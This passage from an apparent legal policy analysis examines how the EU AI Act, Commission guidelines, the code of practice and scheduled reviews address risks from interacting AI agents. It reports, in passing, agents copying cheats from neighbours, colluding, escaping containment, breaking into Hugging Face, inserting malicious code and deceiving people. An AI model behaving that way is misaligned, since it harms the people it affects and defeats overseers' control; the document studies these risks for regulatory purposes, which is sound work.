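| 96(1)(e) | Relationship with product law and other Union law | Which problems belong to other laws, such as data protection law? |
| 96(1)(f) | Definition of an AI system | Is a group of agents one system? |
| 96(1)(g), new | Less duplication for AI in regulated products, by 1 August 2027 | Hardly any |
| 6(5) | High-risk classification, with examples | Can linked agents be high-risk together? |
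| 72(3) | Plans for monitoring systems after sale, by 2 September 2027 | What must a provider record about other agents? |

### What the existing guidelines mean for agents

The Commission can fill gaps in the Act with non-binding guidelines, as it did for general-purpose models in July 2025. The Act defines these models by their generality and gives no number. Under the guidelines' indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The eight-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, so it meets the criterion although it is far below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The Commission can change the 10^23 figure by publishing a new version of the guidelines, but it needs a delegated act to change the systemic-risk threshold.

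Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Suppose a start-up trains the earlier 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion more tokens to make a purchasing agent. That takes about 4.2 × 10^21 operations, or less than 0.1% of the computation used in the original training. The start-up would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. Adding tools, memory and instructions requires no training, so almost no company that builds agents will become a model provider under this rule. Nannini and Smith point out that a court could choose a different criterion.

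The Commission has gone further on transparency. Nugteren reports that its draft guidelines of May 2026 brought agents within Article 50 and treated an exchange of actions, not only of content, as interaction. If a provider can't reliably tell whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever such contact is likely. The Commission approved the content of the final text on 20 July. According to the cover note to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the guidelines apply only after formal adoption, once all language versions are ready. The duties they explain began on 2 August. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen named agents alongside chatbots in the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers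 and deployers* (2026), which suggests that the final text kept agents in scope.

This helps a person who receives an email from a supplier's agent, but it does nothing when agents exchange messages only with each other. Nugteren would extend Article 50 so that providers disclose when several agents have contributed to an output. The aim is reasonable, but the change seems to require an amendment, because Article 50(1) requires providers to tell people only that they are dealing with an AI system, not how many systems contributed.

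The European Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on high-risk classification. It published a draft on 19 May for comments until 23 June, and doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since. A consultation draft probably doesn't limit the Commission's discretion as the guidelines in Dansk Rørindustri did, so companies can't yet rely on the draft's treatment of agents.

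Nugteren criticises the draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents under Article 73 for giving users, researchers and civil society no way to report failures that are easier to see from outside, such as similar behaviour by several companies' agents. The AI Office could fix this without a change in the law by voluntarily accepting such reports, but it couldn't use guidelines to make providers respond to them.

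### Treating a group of agents as one system

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems contain its most important interpretation for agents so far. They would treat several AI systems as one if "their combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". A component would not count as part of the combined system if it is genuinely separable, is put into service independently and doesn't contribute to a high-risk purpose.

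Suppose a recruitment firm buys a search agent, a screening agent and an interview agent from three makers, then links and configures them for the single purpose of producing a shortlist. Commission guidelines that treat the linked agents as one AI system would be interpreting the Act. The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) doesn't limit the number of models or components, so a court could reach the same reading without the guidelines.

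Treating several agents as one system isn't always the stricter reading. Nannini and Smith give the example of an agent that delegates work to three specialised agents. The product could be one system or four, depending on whether the specialised agents are also sold separately. If it is one system, it needs one assessment instead of four, and the makers of the specialised agents may need only the written agreement with the provider that Article 25(4) requires. The Commission should therefore make clear that an agent sold for recruiting staff remains a high-risk system in its own right, even after a customer builds it into a larger product.

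The retailer's, supplier's and bank's agents, by contrast, have no combined intended purpose, because nobody intends anything for the three together. Their linked actions do have a joint result, a delivery that someone has paid for. Agents can produce "joint outputs" like this without a common plan, but the draft also requires their linked actions to serve "an intended high-risk purpose", so it doesn't cover these three. If the Commission dropped that condition, it would create a system without a provider, which the Act doesn't allow for. Nugteren also concludes that the draft doesn't cover agents under separate control.

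Platforms fall in between. A hiring platform that sends every candidate through a fixed series of outside agents has arguably configured a system, regardless of who made them, while a marketplace that only connects buyers' agents with sellers' agents has not. The final guidelines could usefully include one example of each.

### Treating the assembler as the provider

If a group of agents is one system, someone must be its provider. A company can be a provider without selling anything, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The recruitment firm fits the definition fairly well, since it has created a new combination of agents and uses it in its own business.

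The firm could also become a provider under Article 25(1) by changing the purpose of an existing agent. The original maker has a duty to cooperate only in that case. If the firm has built a new system, it has no original provider and depends on the agreements it negotiates with its suppliers. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. A firm that assembles a system could easily end up responsible for parts it can't examine.

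Several companies may also qualify as providers at once. Nannini and Smith describe an agent built from one company's model and another's coordination software, which a third company configures for its own use. Each would have to check whether it has become a provider. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by presuming that the provider of the combined system is whoever decided which agents work together. Courts could accept this presumption if companies could rebut it.

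The presumption fails when nobody makes that decision. Some agents search registries for tools and partners while they work, and may deal with an agent that didn't exist when the provider had its system assessed. The Commission could reasonably hold the provider responsible for letting its agent choose partners freely, because that freedom is a feature of the provider's system. It couldn't declare the company the provider of every group its agent joins, because the company doesn't develop the other agents or put them into service. For the same reason, the organisation that publishes a communication protocol isn't the provider of the agents that use it. Making the company responsible for those groups, or the organisation responsible for those agents, would require an amendment.

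### Reading Article 15(4) as a duty to test

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors, faults or inconsistencies, particularly those due to interaction with people or other systems. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale. Together, these provisions support a duty to test an agent alongside other agents whenever the provider can foresee that it will interact with them. This is a natural reading, and arguably the only one that gives the reference to other systems much practical effect.

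No provider can test everything an agent might do. Nannini and Smith note that an agent that has *k* tools and takes *n* steps can follow up to *kⁿ* paths. With 20 tools and five steps, that is 3.2 million paths, not counting what other agents do. Nugteren therefore proposes testing agents by type of situation: competitive pressure, conflicting instructions, and coordination with systems that have other objectives.

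Such tests can require few runs if the effects are large. At the rates Vaid found, a tester who ran an agent 20 times alone and 20 times after showing it an accepted cheat would expect about one cheat in the first group and 19 in the second. Detecting smaller effects would take many more runs, and someone would first have to design equivalent tests for tasks such as hiring.

Testing with competitors' agents is harder to arrange. The Commission can't use guidelines to make a company lend its agent to a rival. But the Omnibus now lets the AI Office set up a regulatory sandbox for the systems it supervises. The Office could invite several providers to test their agents there together, though taking part would be voluntary.

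The main limit on guidelines is Article 15(4)'s phrase "errors, faults or inconsistencies". If ten companies' pricing agents all work as designed and prices still keep rising, no agent has made an error. The article also covers protecting a system from disturbances around it, not protecting others from the system. Gardhouse and Oueslati add that the Act deals with robustness mainly through technical redundancy, such as backups, and less through subtler failures, such as gradually shifting objectives. Guidelines can correct that emphasis. But if they required a provider to show that a whole market stays stable when its agent joins, they would replace the Act's duty with a new one.

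### Monitoring after sale and the 2027 template

Article 72(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse, "where relevant", how their systems interact with other AI systems after sale. The Act doesn't explain when this is relevant. The Commission could say that it always is when an agent exchanges messages or makes transactions with agents that its provider doesn't control. This would make the analysis a routine duty in those cases without amending the Act.

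The best opportunity to do this is the guidance on monitoring plans. Under Article 72(3), as the European Union amended it in July 2026, the Commission must adopt this guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The plan itself is compulsory and forms part of the technical documentation, so an authority can ask to see it. A good template would have providers record:

- which kinds of outside agents the system deals with, and how often
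- how the logs identify the agent on the other side
- which patterns would suggest trouble, such as a sudden rise in cancelled orders
- at what point the provider investigates, and whom it contacts.

A high-risk agent might assign shifts to warehouse workers using delivery times from other companies' agents. If those agents start revising their estimates in response to one another, the shift plan may change every few minutes and workers may lose their rest periods. The provider could notice this pattern within a day if it counted revisions and recorded which agents caused them, but it would see nothing wrong if it monitored only its own agent's accuracy.

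The template will be weaker than the one the legislature first planned. The original Act required a binding implementing act that set out both a template and the elements every plan must contain. The Omnibus removed the power to adopt one, and recital 41 describes the new template as voluntary and presents the flexibility this gives providers as a benefit. A provider can therefore leave out the section on other agents, though it would still have to analyse interaction where relevant, and an authority could use the template as evidence of what a careful provider does.

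The deadline for the template is only three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin, and most providers will have designed their monitoring by then. It would have more influence if the Commission published a draft early in 2027.

Each provider would still see only its own side of an exchange. The guidance could recommend a common log format and suggest that providers name a contact for urgent warnings from other companies. But it couldn't require them to open their logs to one another, because Article 72 gives a provider duties only for its own system. A binding duty to share would need new legislation. Nannini and Smith note that the Act cannot compel cooperation from the services an agent selects while running, and that recital 88 only encourages it.

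### Proposals from The Future Society and from Nannini and Smith

Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet wrote *Ahead of the Curve* (June 2025) for The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The report groups measures for agents into risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls on deployment, and human oversight, and divides the work among model providers, system providers and deployers. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk about the report, Staes-Polet gives model providers particular responsibility because they have the most expertise and resources.

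This is attractive because a few model providers could improve thousands of agents at once by making their models less likely to copy bad behaviour. But model providers often can't see where the trouble arises, because they don't know what their customers' agents may buy or sign, or which other agents they will meet. Nugteren would instead divide responsibility according to what each party can see. Model providers would document how their models are known to behave among other agents and state where they haven't tested this. System providers and deployers would do most of the testing in the actual setting.

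Nugteren's division of responsibilities fits ecosystem risk better, although small deployers may be unable to do their share. The two approaches are compatible if model providers supply the tests and deployers run them. Gardhouse and Oueslati, also of The Future Society, have since asked the AI Office to decide how much of this model providers are responsible for.

Oueslati and Staes-Polet also suggest updating the high-risk list for agents. Relatedly, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) would classify any sufficiently autonomous system as high-risk, whatever its field. Nugteren considers this worth exploring under the Commission's Article 7 power. Guidelines couldn't make this change, and a delegated act could make it only within the eight existing areas.

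Nannini and Smith focus more on what one company should do now. They propose twelve steps for providers of agents, two of which matter most here. The first is to limit an agent's permissions through controls outside the model. An agent that summarises emails should have read-only access, so that it can't send or delete anything, regardless of the instructions it receives. They base this on Article 15(4), although the Act's rule on attacks by outsiders is in Article 15(5). The measure would also limit the damage when one agent misleads another.

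The other step addresses drift, or gradual changes in an agent's behaviour after sale. Providers would save regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with what they originally assessed, and reassess it when the difference passes a set limit. This is relevant to the guidelines that the Commission must issue on substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Nannini and Smith wouldn't count adaptation as substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. They would probably count unplanned learning that alters the model itself, and they consider emergent drift the hardest case.

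Interacting agents make that case even harder. In Vaid's networks, agents began to cheat after reading their neighbours' code, even though nobody had changed the model or its instructions. The Commission could interpret the system as including an agent's lasting memory, so that a harmful change in memory can be a substantial modification. But it couldn't treat a change in the neighbours' behaviour as a modification of the agent, because Article 3(23) requires a change to the system itself.

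There are two good objections to Nannini and Smith's approach. The first is that strict guidelines could demand evidence that no provider can produce, since they acknowledge that nobody has yet published adequate methods for measuring drift in groups of agents. They would accept this result, because they hold that providers can't lawfully sell high-risk agents with untraceable drift. The second is that their claim in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding was premature, and the Omnibus has since postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

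The other objection is that both steps protect one agent at a time. Nannini and Smith cite research on attacks that pass from agent to agent and on secret coordination between apparently harmless agents, and accept that securing each agent separately stops neither. They call for controls on the communication between agents. Guidelines can recommend such controls, but the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for a channel that nobody owns.

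### What the code of practice asks of model providers

The code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to the problem than any guidelines do. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk and explains how they can meet their duties under Article 55. Appendix 1.3 lists sources of systemic risk in three groups:

| Group | Entries that bear on agents |
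|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools, evading human oversight |
| Propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in certain ways | Colluding with other AI models or systems; miscoordination or conflict with them |
| Other sources | Access to tools, including other AI; the level of human oversight; interactions with other AI models or systems |

These entries almost exactly match the three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe, but their position in the code limits their effect. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Collusion and conflict aren't on that list. A provider must consider them when it looks for other systemic risks. If it concludes that they don't lead to one, it must evaluate its model for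 collusion only if collusion contributes to one of the four listed risks, for example by helping agents escape human control.

The code also lets providers choose their safety measures. Its examples include techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", and it mentions model identification, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. A signatory can comply without using any of these.

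Nugteren argues that testing a model's propensities can't detect behaviour that exists only when models interact. This holds for mixed groups of agents, since a provider usually can't run a competitor's unreleased model or reproduce the way customers have set up their agents. But the argument is slightly too broad, because Vaid measured how the same model behaves alone and among others, and a provider could do the same with copies of its own model.

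The AI Office could make these passages more precise without reopening the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) does this for Commitment 8, which covers who manages systemic risk within a company. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a checklist. A similar study of collusion and conflict could describe a minimum group test. The study would not be binding, but signatories would at least know what a reasonable assessor expects.

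### Who signed, and how the code can change

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list.

These absences matter for agents. Nannini and Smith name seven main suppliers of the models behind today's agents: Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba (through its Qwen models), Meta, Mistral and xAI. Four had signed the safety chapter, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had not. All three have released models that anyone can download, so agents built on them can run without the model developer's knowledge. If their models pose systemic risk, these companies still have the duties in Article 55, but they must show compliance in some other way and needn't follow the code's list of propensities.

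Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of the code "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge. The Act sets no date for a review and doesn't let the Commission rewrite the code alone. A revision could add collusion and conflict to the list of risks that signatories must always assess, or commit signatories to warn one another about dangerous interactions. Guidelines can't impose such a commitment, but the code could include one because it is voluntary. However, a signatory could presumably refuse the new version, and the companies with the most to disclose would have the most reason to refuse.

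Until July 2026, the original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union. It was never clear what this would have meant for companies that hadn't signed, but it would at least have made the code more than a voluntary agreement. The Omnibus removed this power. The Commission now assesses whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, taking utmost account of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

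Under Recital 41, codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A company that follows a harmonised standard benefits from such a presumption, so an authority has to show that it has broken the rules. A signatory can only use the code to help demonstrate compliance. Nannini and Smith, writing before the amendment, list the code as creating a presumption, but that position is no longer tenable and may never have been.

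Article 56(9), which the Omnibus left unchanged, may still give the Commission a stronger power. It lets the Commission adopt binding common rules for the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 if a code isn't ready by 2 August 2025 or turns out to be inadequate. The Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate just before that date. If the Commission later decided that the code no longer adequately covered models that run as interacting agents, it could try to replace the relevant parts with an implementing act, which would also bind companies that never signed the code. A provider would argue that the power lapsed in August 2025. The wording supports either reading, because the date clearly applies to an unfinished code but less clearly to an inadequate one. Even if the power survives, the Commission could only specify how each provider meets its existing duties, so it could require tests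 of interacting agents as a group but could not make providers jointly responsible for the group.

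## What the scheduled reviews require and what the first one found

Making several providers jointly responsible for a group of agents would require a new law, and in most fields only the Commission can propose one. Article 112 of the AI Act sets deadlines for the Commission to assess whether the Act needs changing, but not for making any changes.

### The calendar

The dates below come from *Article 112*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision. The Digital Omnibus postponed many of the Act's duties but did not change these dates.

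| Due | What the Commission must assess | What it could cover for interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every year, for as long as the delegated powers last | High-risk uses in Annex III and banned practices in Article 5 | New uses within the eight areas, or a new ban |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | New or wider area headings, transparency duties in Article 50, supervision and governance | An area for agents that shop or trade; sharing of incident data between authorities |
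| 2 August 2028 | The AI Office's functioning, powers and resources | Whether the Office can investigate an incident that involves several companies |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for systems that aren't high-risk | A code for agents that deal with one another |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Progress on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose models | Nothing |
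| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the Union needs an agency to enforce it | Definitions, roles and duties |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the Act's first years, and again the need for an agency | Who supervises agents that belong to different companies |

The yearly check doesn't require the Commission to look at the definitions, the duties of model providers or the compute threshold, and no scheduled review has to cover them before August 2029. The 2028 report on supervision and governance looks more promising for addressing ecosystem risk, because much of the problem is that each provider and each authority sees only its own part of an interaction.

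The separate report on the AI Office will have to cover staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The Omnibus requires the Union to give the Office adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money depends on the annual budget.

The Omnibus postponed the duties but not the reviews, so the 2028 reports will come very early. Providers of systems on the high-risk list will have had duties for only eight months, and the duties for AI in regulated products start on the day the reports are due. People will still be able to argue in 2028 that it is too soon to change the Act.

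The full evaluation is due a few weeks after the 2029 European elections and a few months before the current Commission's term ends, so the outgoing Commission could easily publish the report and leave any proposal to its successor. If the new Commission made a proposal in early 2030 and negotiations took as long as those on the original Act, the amendment would arrive in 2033. If they moved as quickly as those on the Omnibus, it could arrive before the end of 2030.

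### Who could compel a proposal

The Commission must write all of these reports, but Article 112(10) requires it to propose amendments only "if necessary", and the 2029 and 2031 evaluations must come with a proposal only "where appropriate". The Commission decides whether each condition is met. It can also propose amendments without waiting for a review, as it did when it proposed the Omnibus six months before finishing its first yearly report.

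Nobody can legally force the Commission to propose an amendment on agents. Parliament can request a proposal by a majority of its members under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and the Council can do so by a simple majority under Article 241. The Commission may refuse either request if it gives reasons. A million citizens can also request a proposal through a European citizens' initiative, but in Puppinck (C-418/18 P, 2019) the Court of Justice confirmed that a successful initiative doesn't oblige the Commission to make one.

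Suing the Commission for failing to act works only where the law leaves it no choice. Sweden won such a case in 2015 (T-521/14) because the Commission had missed the deadline, set by a regulation on biocides, for adopting criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals. A government or Parliament could probably win a case over an overdue Article 112 report, but would almost certainly lose one over a missing proposal, because the words "if necessary" let the Commission decide whether to make one.

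When a bill to amend the Act is already under negotiation, Parliament and the Council have the more practical option of adding the rule they want to it. The ban on AI-generated intimate images became law this way.

### How the Commission carried out the first review

The first yearly report was due in August 2025. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, it was late because the Commission had more urgent priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that the Commission still hadn't finished it. The Commission adopted it on 20 May 2026 as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234).

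The Act gives no criteria for adding a ban, so the Commission inferred two from the purpose of Article 5, both of which must be met. First, the AI practice must undermine EU values or the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights and not fall under an existing ban. Second, other EU law must not fully cover the practice.

For new high-risk uses, the Commission followed the criteria in Article 7, which compare a new use with those already listed. It stressed that it needs "a demonstrable and comparable risk" to add a use, and that novelty and public concern aren't enough. The review didn't cover area headings or AI systems in regulated products.

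One of the first review's three sources of evidence was a consultation of the member states, which the Commission held through subgroups of the AI Board in May and June 2025. Most of those present saw no need for new bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many also saw no need to change the high-risk list, and seven of them said so in writing. They thought it was too early for changes because the bans had applied only since February 2025, enforcement hadn't begun and the high-risk rules weren't yet in force.

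This is a good reason to wait before judging whether the existing rules work. It is a weaker reason to wait on risks that no rule covers, because authorities learn little about those risks by enforcing the rules they have.

The Commission also held a public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 93 from business and other associations, and 56 from civil society organisations. Slightly more than 10% of respondents wanted new bans, and around 20% wanted additions to the high-risk list or questioned its area headings. The Commission reported that many respondents considered the lists adequate, but it included everyone who left the question blank, so the level of support is unclear.

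The third source was the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The monitor uses AI to collect reports of harm, mostly from the media. It held 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, which the Commission sorted into six groups:

- outside the Act's scope, or sufficiently covered by other EU law (almost half)
- likely to fall under the rules for regulated products (about 10%)
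- likely to fall under the transparency duties
- hypothetical, with no harm so far
- possibly relevant to the bans (about 20%)
- possibly relevant to the high-risk list (about 10%).

Only the last two groups, roughly 1,100 incidents, received a closer look. The Commission acknowledged that the database is incomplete and unverified, and that its summaries were often too short to classify an incident precisely.

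### What the Commission concluded

The Commission identified one potential gap in the bans and put a range of other uses under observation.

| Subject | Who or what raised it | The Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Consultation and incidents | Existing bans don't cover the systems that make them |
| Systems intended to make or spread malware | One member state | Other EU law seems sufficient |
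| Self-help chatbots and AI companions | One member state and the consultation | Most fit no listed use; gather evidence |
| Decisions on driving, firearms and explosives licences | One member state | Scant evidence of high risk |
| Emotion recognition in areas such as migration | Consultation | No evidence that high-risk rules are too weak |
| Manipulative and addictive design | Consultation | The worst cases are already banned |
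| Tenant screening, utilities and more types of insurance | Consultation | Gather data on actual harm |
| Debt collection | Consultation | Watch use and harm |
| Critical infrastructure beyond safety components | Consultation | Watch use and harm |
| Scams and financial fraud | Consultation and incidents | Possibly banned already if the financial harm is significant |
| Political disinformation | Incidents | Partly covered; clarify in guidelines |

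The Commission recommended no change to the high-risk list because it first wanted more practical experience from national authorities and regulatory sandboxes. It also wrote that the bans could be evaluated more substantively only after they had applied for at least a year. By 20 May 2026 they had applied for more than fifteen months, so this statement seems to date from an earlier draft.

The Commission's treatment of self-help chatbots suggests that it would want a lot of evidence before acting on agents. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, points out that these chatbots have caused documented deaths in Europe and still fall outside the high-risk rules. The Commission chose only to monitor them, even though they are a simpler case than an agent ecosystem, since each chatbot has one provider and an identifiable user.

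### What the review omits

The report has 65 numbered paragraphs, and none mentions AI agents or interaction between AI systems. It discusses interaction only between people and chatbots, and between the Act and other laws. Yet the day before the report, the Commission had published draft guidelines that treat some linked agents as a single high-risk system.

Old evidence probably explains part of the omission. The incidents the report covered ran only to May 2025, and the consultation closed that July, when far fewer companies used agents. But the Commission had ten months to address the omission before it adopted the report, and it did update the text to mention its Omnibus proposal of November 2025.

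The member state's suggestion about malware came closest to addressing agent ecosystems. The Commission answered that existing law seemed to cover the risk, citing a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, among other laws. That directive makes intentional attacks a crime, so it applies much more clearly to a human hacker than to an agent that nobody told to attack. A ban on systems "intended" to make malware would have had the same weakness.

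In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (September 2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations expert body, reported its findings on how agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, and found that the governance challenge is moving from models to agents.

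Respondents also suggested widening the infrastructure entry to cover systems that keep infrastructure reliable, not only safety components. The wider entry could have included the grid forecasts and charging agents discussed earlier, whose effects depend on how others react. The Commission put the idea under observation, and two months later the legislature narrowed the definition of a safety component.

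### Whether this method could find an ecosystem risk

If the incident database had included the rise in German fuel prices, the Commission would probably have treated it as a matter for competition law and set it aside at the first step. The Commission examined in detail only the incidents that might concern the bans or the high-risk list, so the sorting wouldn't have revealed that competition law has trouble with price rises that involve no agreement.

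The courier who works for three delivery platforms might not be in the database at all. A newspaper could report an exhausted rider's accident without knowing that three agents had filled the day with jobs. If the Commission did receive the case, it would compare each platform's system with the listed uses separately. Each would look fairly harmless, so the Commission would miss the risk they create together.

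The Commission limited its analysis to damage that had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur. Experiments such as Vaid's wouldn't have counted as incidents, because nobody came to harm. This limit is stricter than the law requires, since under Article 7 the Commission must also consider potential harm. The limit also makes it nearly impossible to warn early of a risk that builds slowly and then appears suddenly, as in the Flash Crash.

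The method can still pick up some of what it would otherwise miss, because member states and members of the public can raise any issue, and the Commission promised to follow technological developments and emerging risks before its next assessment. The Commission can also change the method without changing the law, because Article 112(11) leaves the design to the AI Office. The Office could record whether more than one AI system contributed to an incident and who ran each of them. It could also keep near misses and laboratory results in a separate file and revisit them when similar harm appears outside the laboratory.

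Even with better detection, the remedies would be limited. A yearly check can lead to a new high-risk use or ban, but both apply to a system with a provider. If the Office found that harm arose only between systems, it would have to pass the finding on to the 2028 governance report, or the Commission would have to use its general power to propose amendments.

### How the ban on intimate images became law

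The existing bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people didn't cover systems that make sexual images of real people, because those bans concern people whom a system leads into harmful behaviour. The person shown in a fake image has not been led to do anything. The Commission told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that sexual deepfakes were not covered. By the time Bertuzzi reported this on 11 March 2026, both lawmakers and governments were pushing to add a ban to the Omnibus.

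The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March, according to the European Commission's (2026) summary of an AI Board meeting. Negotiators reached a political deal on the Omnibus, including the ban, on 7 May, and the Commission adopted its yearly review thirteen days later. digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a summary on a Portuguese government portal, says the review mentions this deal, but the review describes the Omnibus as still under negotiation. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

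So the review can't have caused the ban. The Commission's analysis may still have helped, because its letter removed the argument that existing law was enough. The recitals to the Omnibus cite Article 112(1) only for the general duty to keep the bans under review. They give the spread of "nudification" apps and the harm to women and children as the reasons for the change.

The ban was possible because people could easily recognise the harm, the Commission admitted that the law had a gap, and a suitable bill was already open. None of these conditions currently holds for interacting agents. Victims of a price spiral, for example, may not know they have been harmed. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported in October that Virkkunen considered the Act adequate for rogue agents because it covers the whole life cycle of very capable models. This reasoning applies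 to one provider's model and leaves out harm that arises between several providers' agents.

Virkkunen has responded to the summer's incidents mostly with enforcement and diplomacy. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a speech in which she mentioned agents that had escaped their environment, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She promised to keep enforcing the Act and pointed to talks in the G7.

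Many campaigners also put enforcement first. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which The Future Society, two other organisations and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders for full enforcement, the means to verify companies' claims, and an international body on AI stability. Their main requests did not include an amendment on interacting agents. That order of priorities seems sensible while enforcement is so new, but it means few people are pressing for the change that ecosystem risk would need.

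A single incident could change this, particularly one with many identifiable victims in Europe. Legislators would then need wording, which they could borrow from the new ban. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make the prohibited images. Whatever its intent, a provider also breaks the ban if the system's design or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

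Legislators could use the same structure for an agent that foreseeably breaks into other companies' systems. It would cover the cases that the malware suggestion would have missed. It could also cover some effects of interaction, such as copied cheating, which a provider can reproduce in tests like Vaid's. The structure works less well for a price spiral among ten companies' agents, because no single agent's design makes the spiral foreseeable and no provider can reproduce it without the other nine.

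A ban would usually be the wrong remedy, because Article 5 is for practices that are abusive by nature and most exchanges between agents are useful. Legislators would more likely need duties to test, share records and warn others. Those are harder than a ban to add to an open bill at short notice, because someone has to decide who bears them.

### Who can contribute to the next review

Under Article 112(9), the Commission must take into account, but doesn't have to follow, the findings of the AI Board, Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources". That last phrase is broad enough to cover the Act's two expert bodies and outside work such as the United Nations experts' brief.

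The AI Board was the only one of the Act's three advisory bodies that could take part in the first review. The Commission's call for members of the Advisory Forum, which represents industry, civil society and academia, closed in September 2025. In April 2026, the civil society group ECNL (2026) published a joint letter complaining that the Forum still hadn't met. The Commission appointed the Forum's members on 1 June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), twelve days after adopting the review. FRA (2026), the EU's fundamental rights agency and a permanent member, says there are 174 other members, chosen from more than 700 applicants.

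The Forum has now come closer than any other body to taking up agents. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the AI Office presented possible subjects for the Forum's advice. Members could choose to discuss AI companions or AI agents in small groups, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The groups reported their main conclusions to the full meeting, but the Commission's summary doesn't include them. The choice of subjects is still informative, because the first review had flagged companions for monitoring but hadn't mentioned agents.

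The scientific panel has more technical expertise but a narrower remit. According to era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), it has 60 independent experts and concentrates on general-purpose models and systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists its first areas of work as evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. Interaction between agents isn't listed separately, but it could come under several of these areas, and members may propose further topics.

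The panel has also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked for all instances in which models had breached containment and asked whether the EU was affected. The answers could give the next review detailed accounts from the companies, which the OECD database lacks, including accounts of incidents that never reached the press. But they will cover only two companies' models, so the review would still miss incidents between the agents of smaller firms.

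The AI Board met two days after the Forum. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Board took stock of AI capabilities and incidents, and member states shared their experience with the bans. Agents weren't a listed topic. The Board's view may matter most because its members represent the governments that would have to accept any amendment in the Council. In 2025, most of those governments wanted to wait.

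The Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group took a broader view of the evidence in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, arguing in November 2026 that traditional guard rails no longer suffice and that regulation should evolve with the technology. They also called for learning from near misses, some of which the first review may have excluded as hypothetical.

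The second yearly assessment is due in 2026, and the Commission will publish a report when the assessment is finished. The Forum has barely begun to discuss agents, so its advice is more likely to influence the 2027 assessment or the 2028 reports.

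## How the simplification drive limits and redirects these powers

The only amendments to the AI Act so far came from a campaign to reduce the burden of EU rules on companies, not from a scheduled review. That campaign has changed both what the Commission may do with its powers and what it has time to do.

### From the Draghi report to the Omnibus

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, set much of the simplification drive's direction in a report on competitiveness that he wrote for the Commission in September 2024. He argued that the number and complexity of EU digital rules hold back European technology companies, and cited the AI Act as an example. In February 2025 the Commission promised to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for companies overall and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones.

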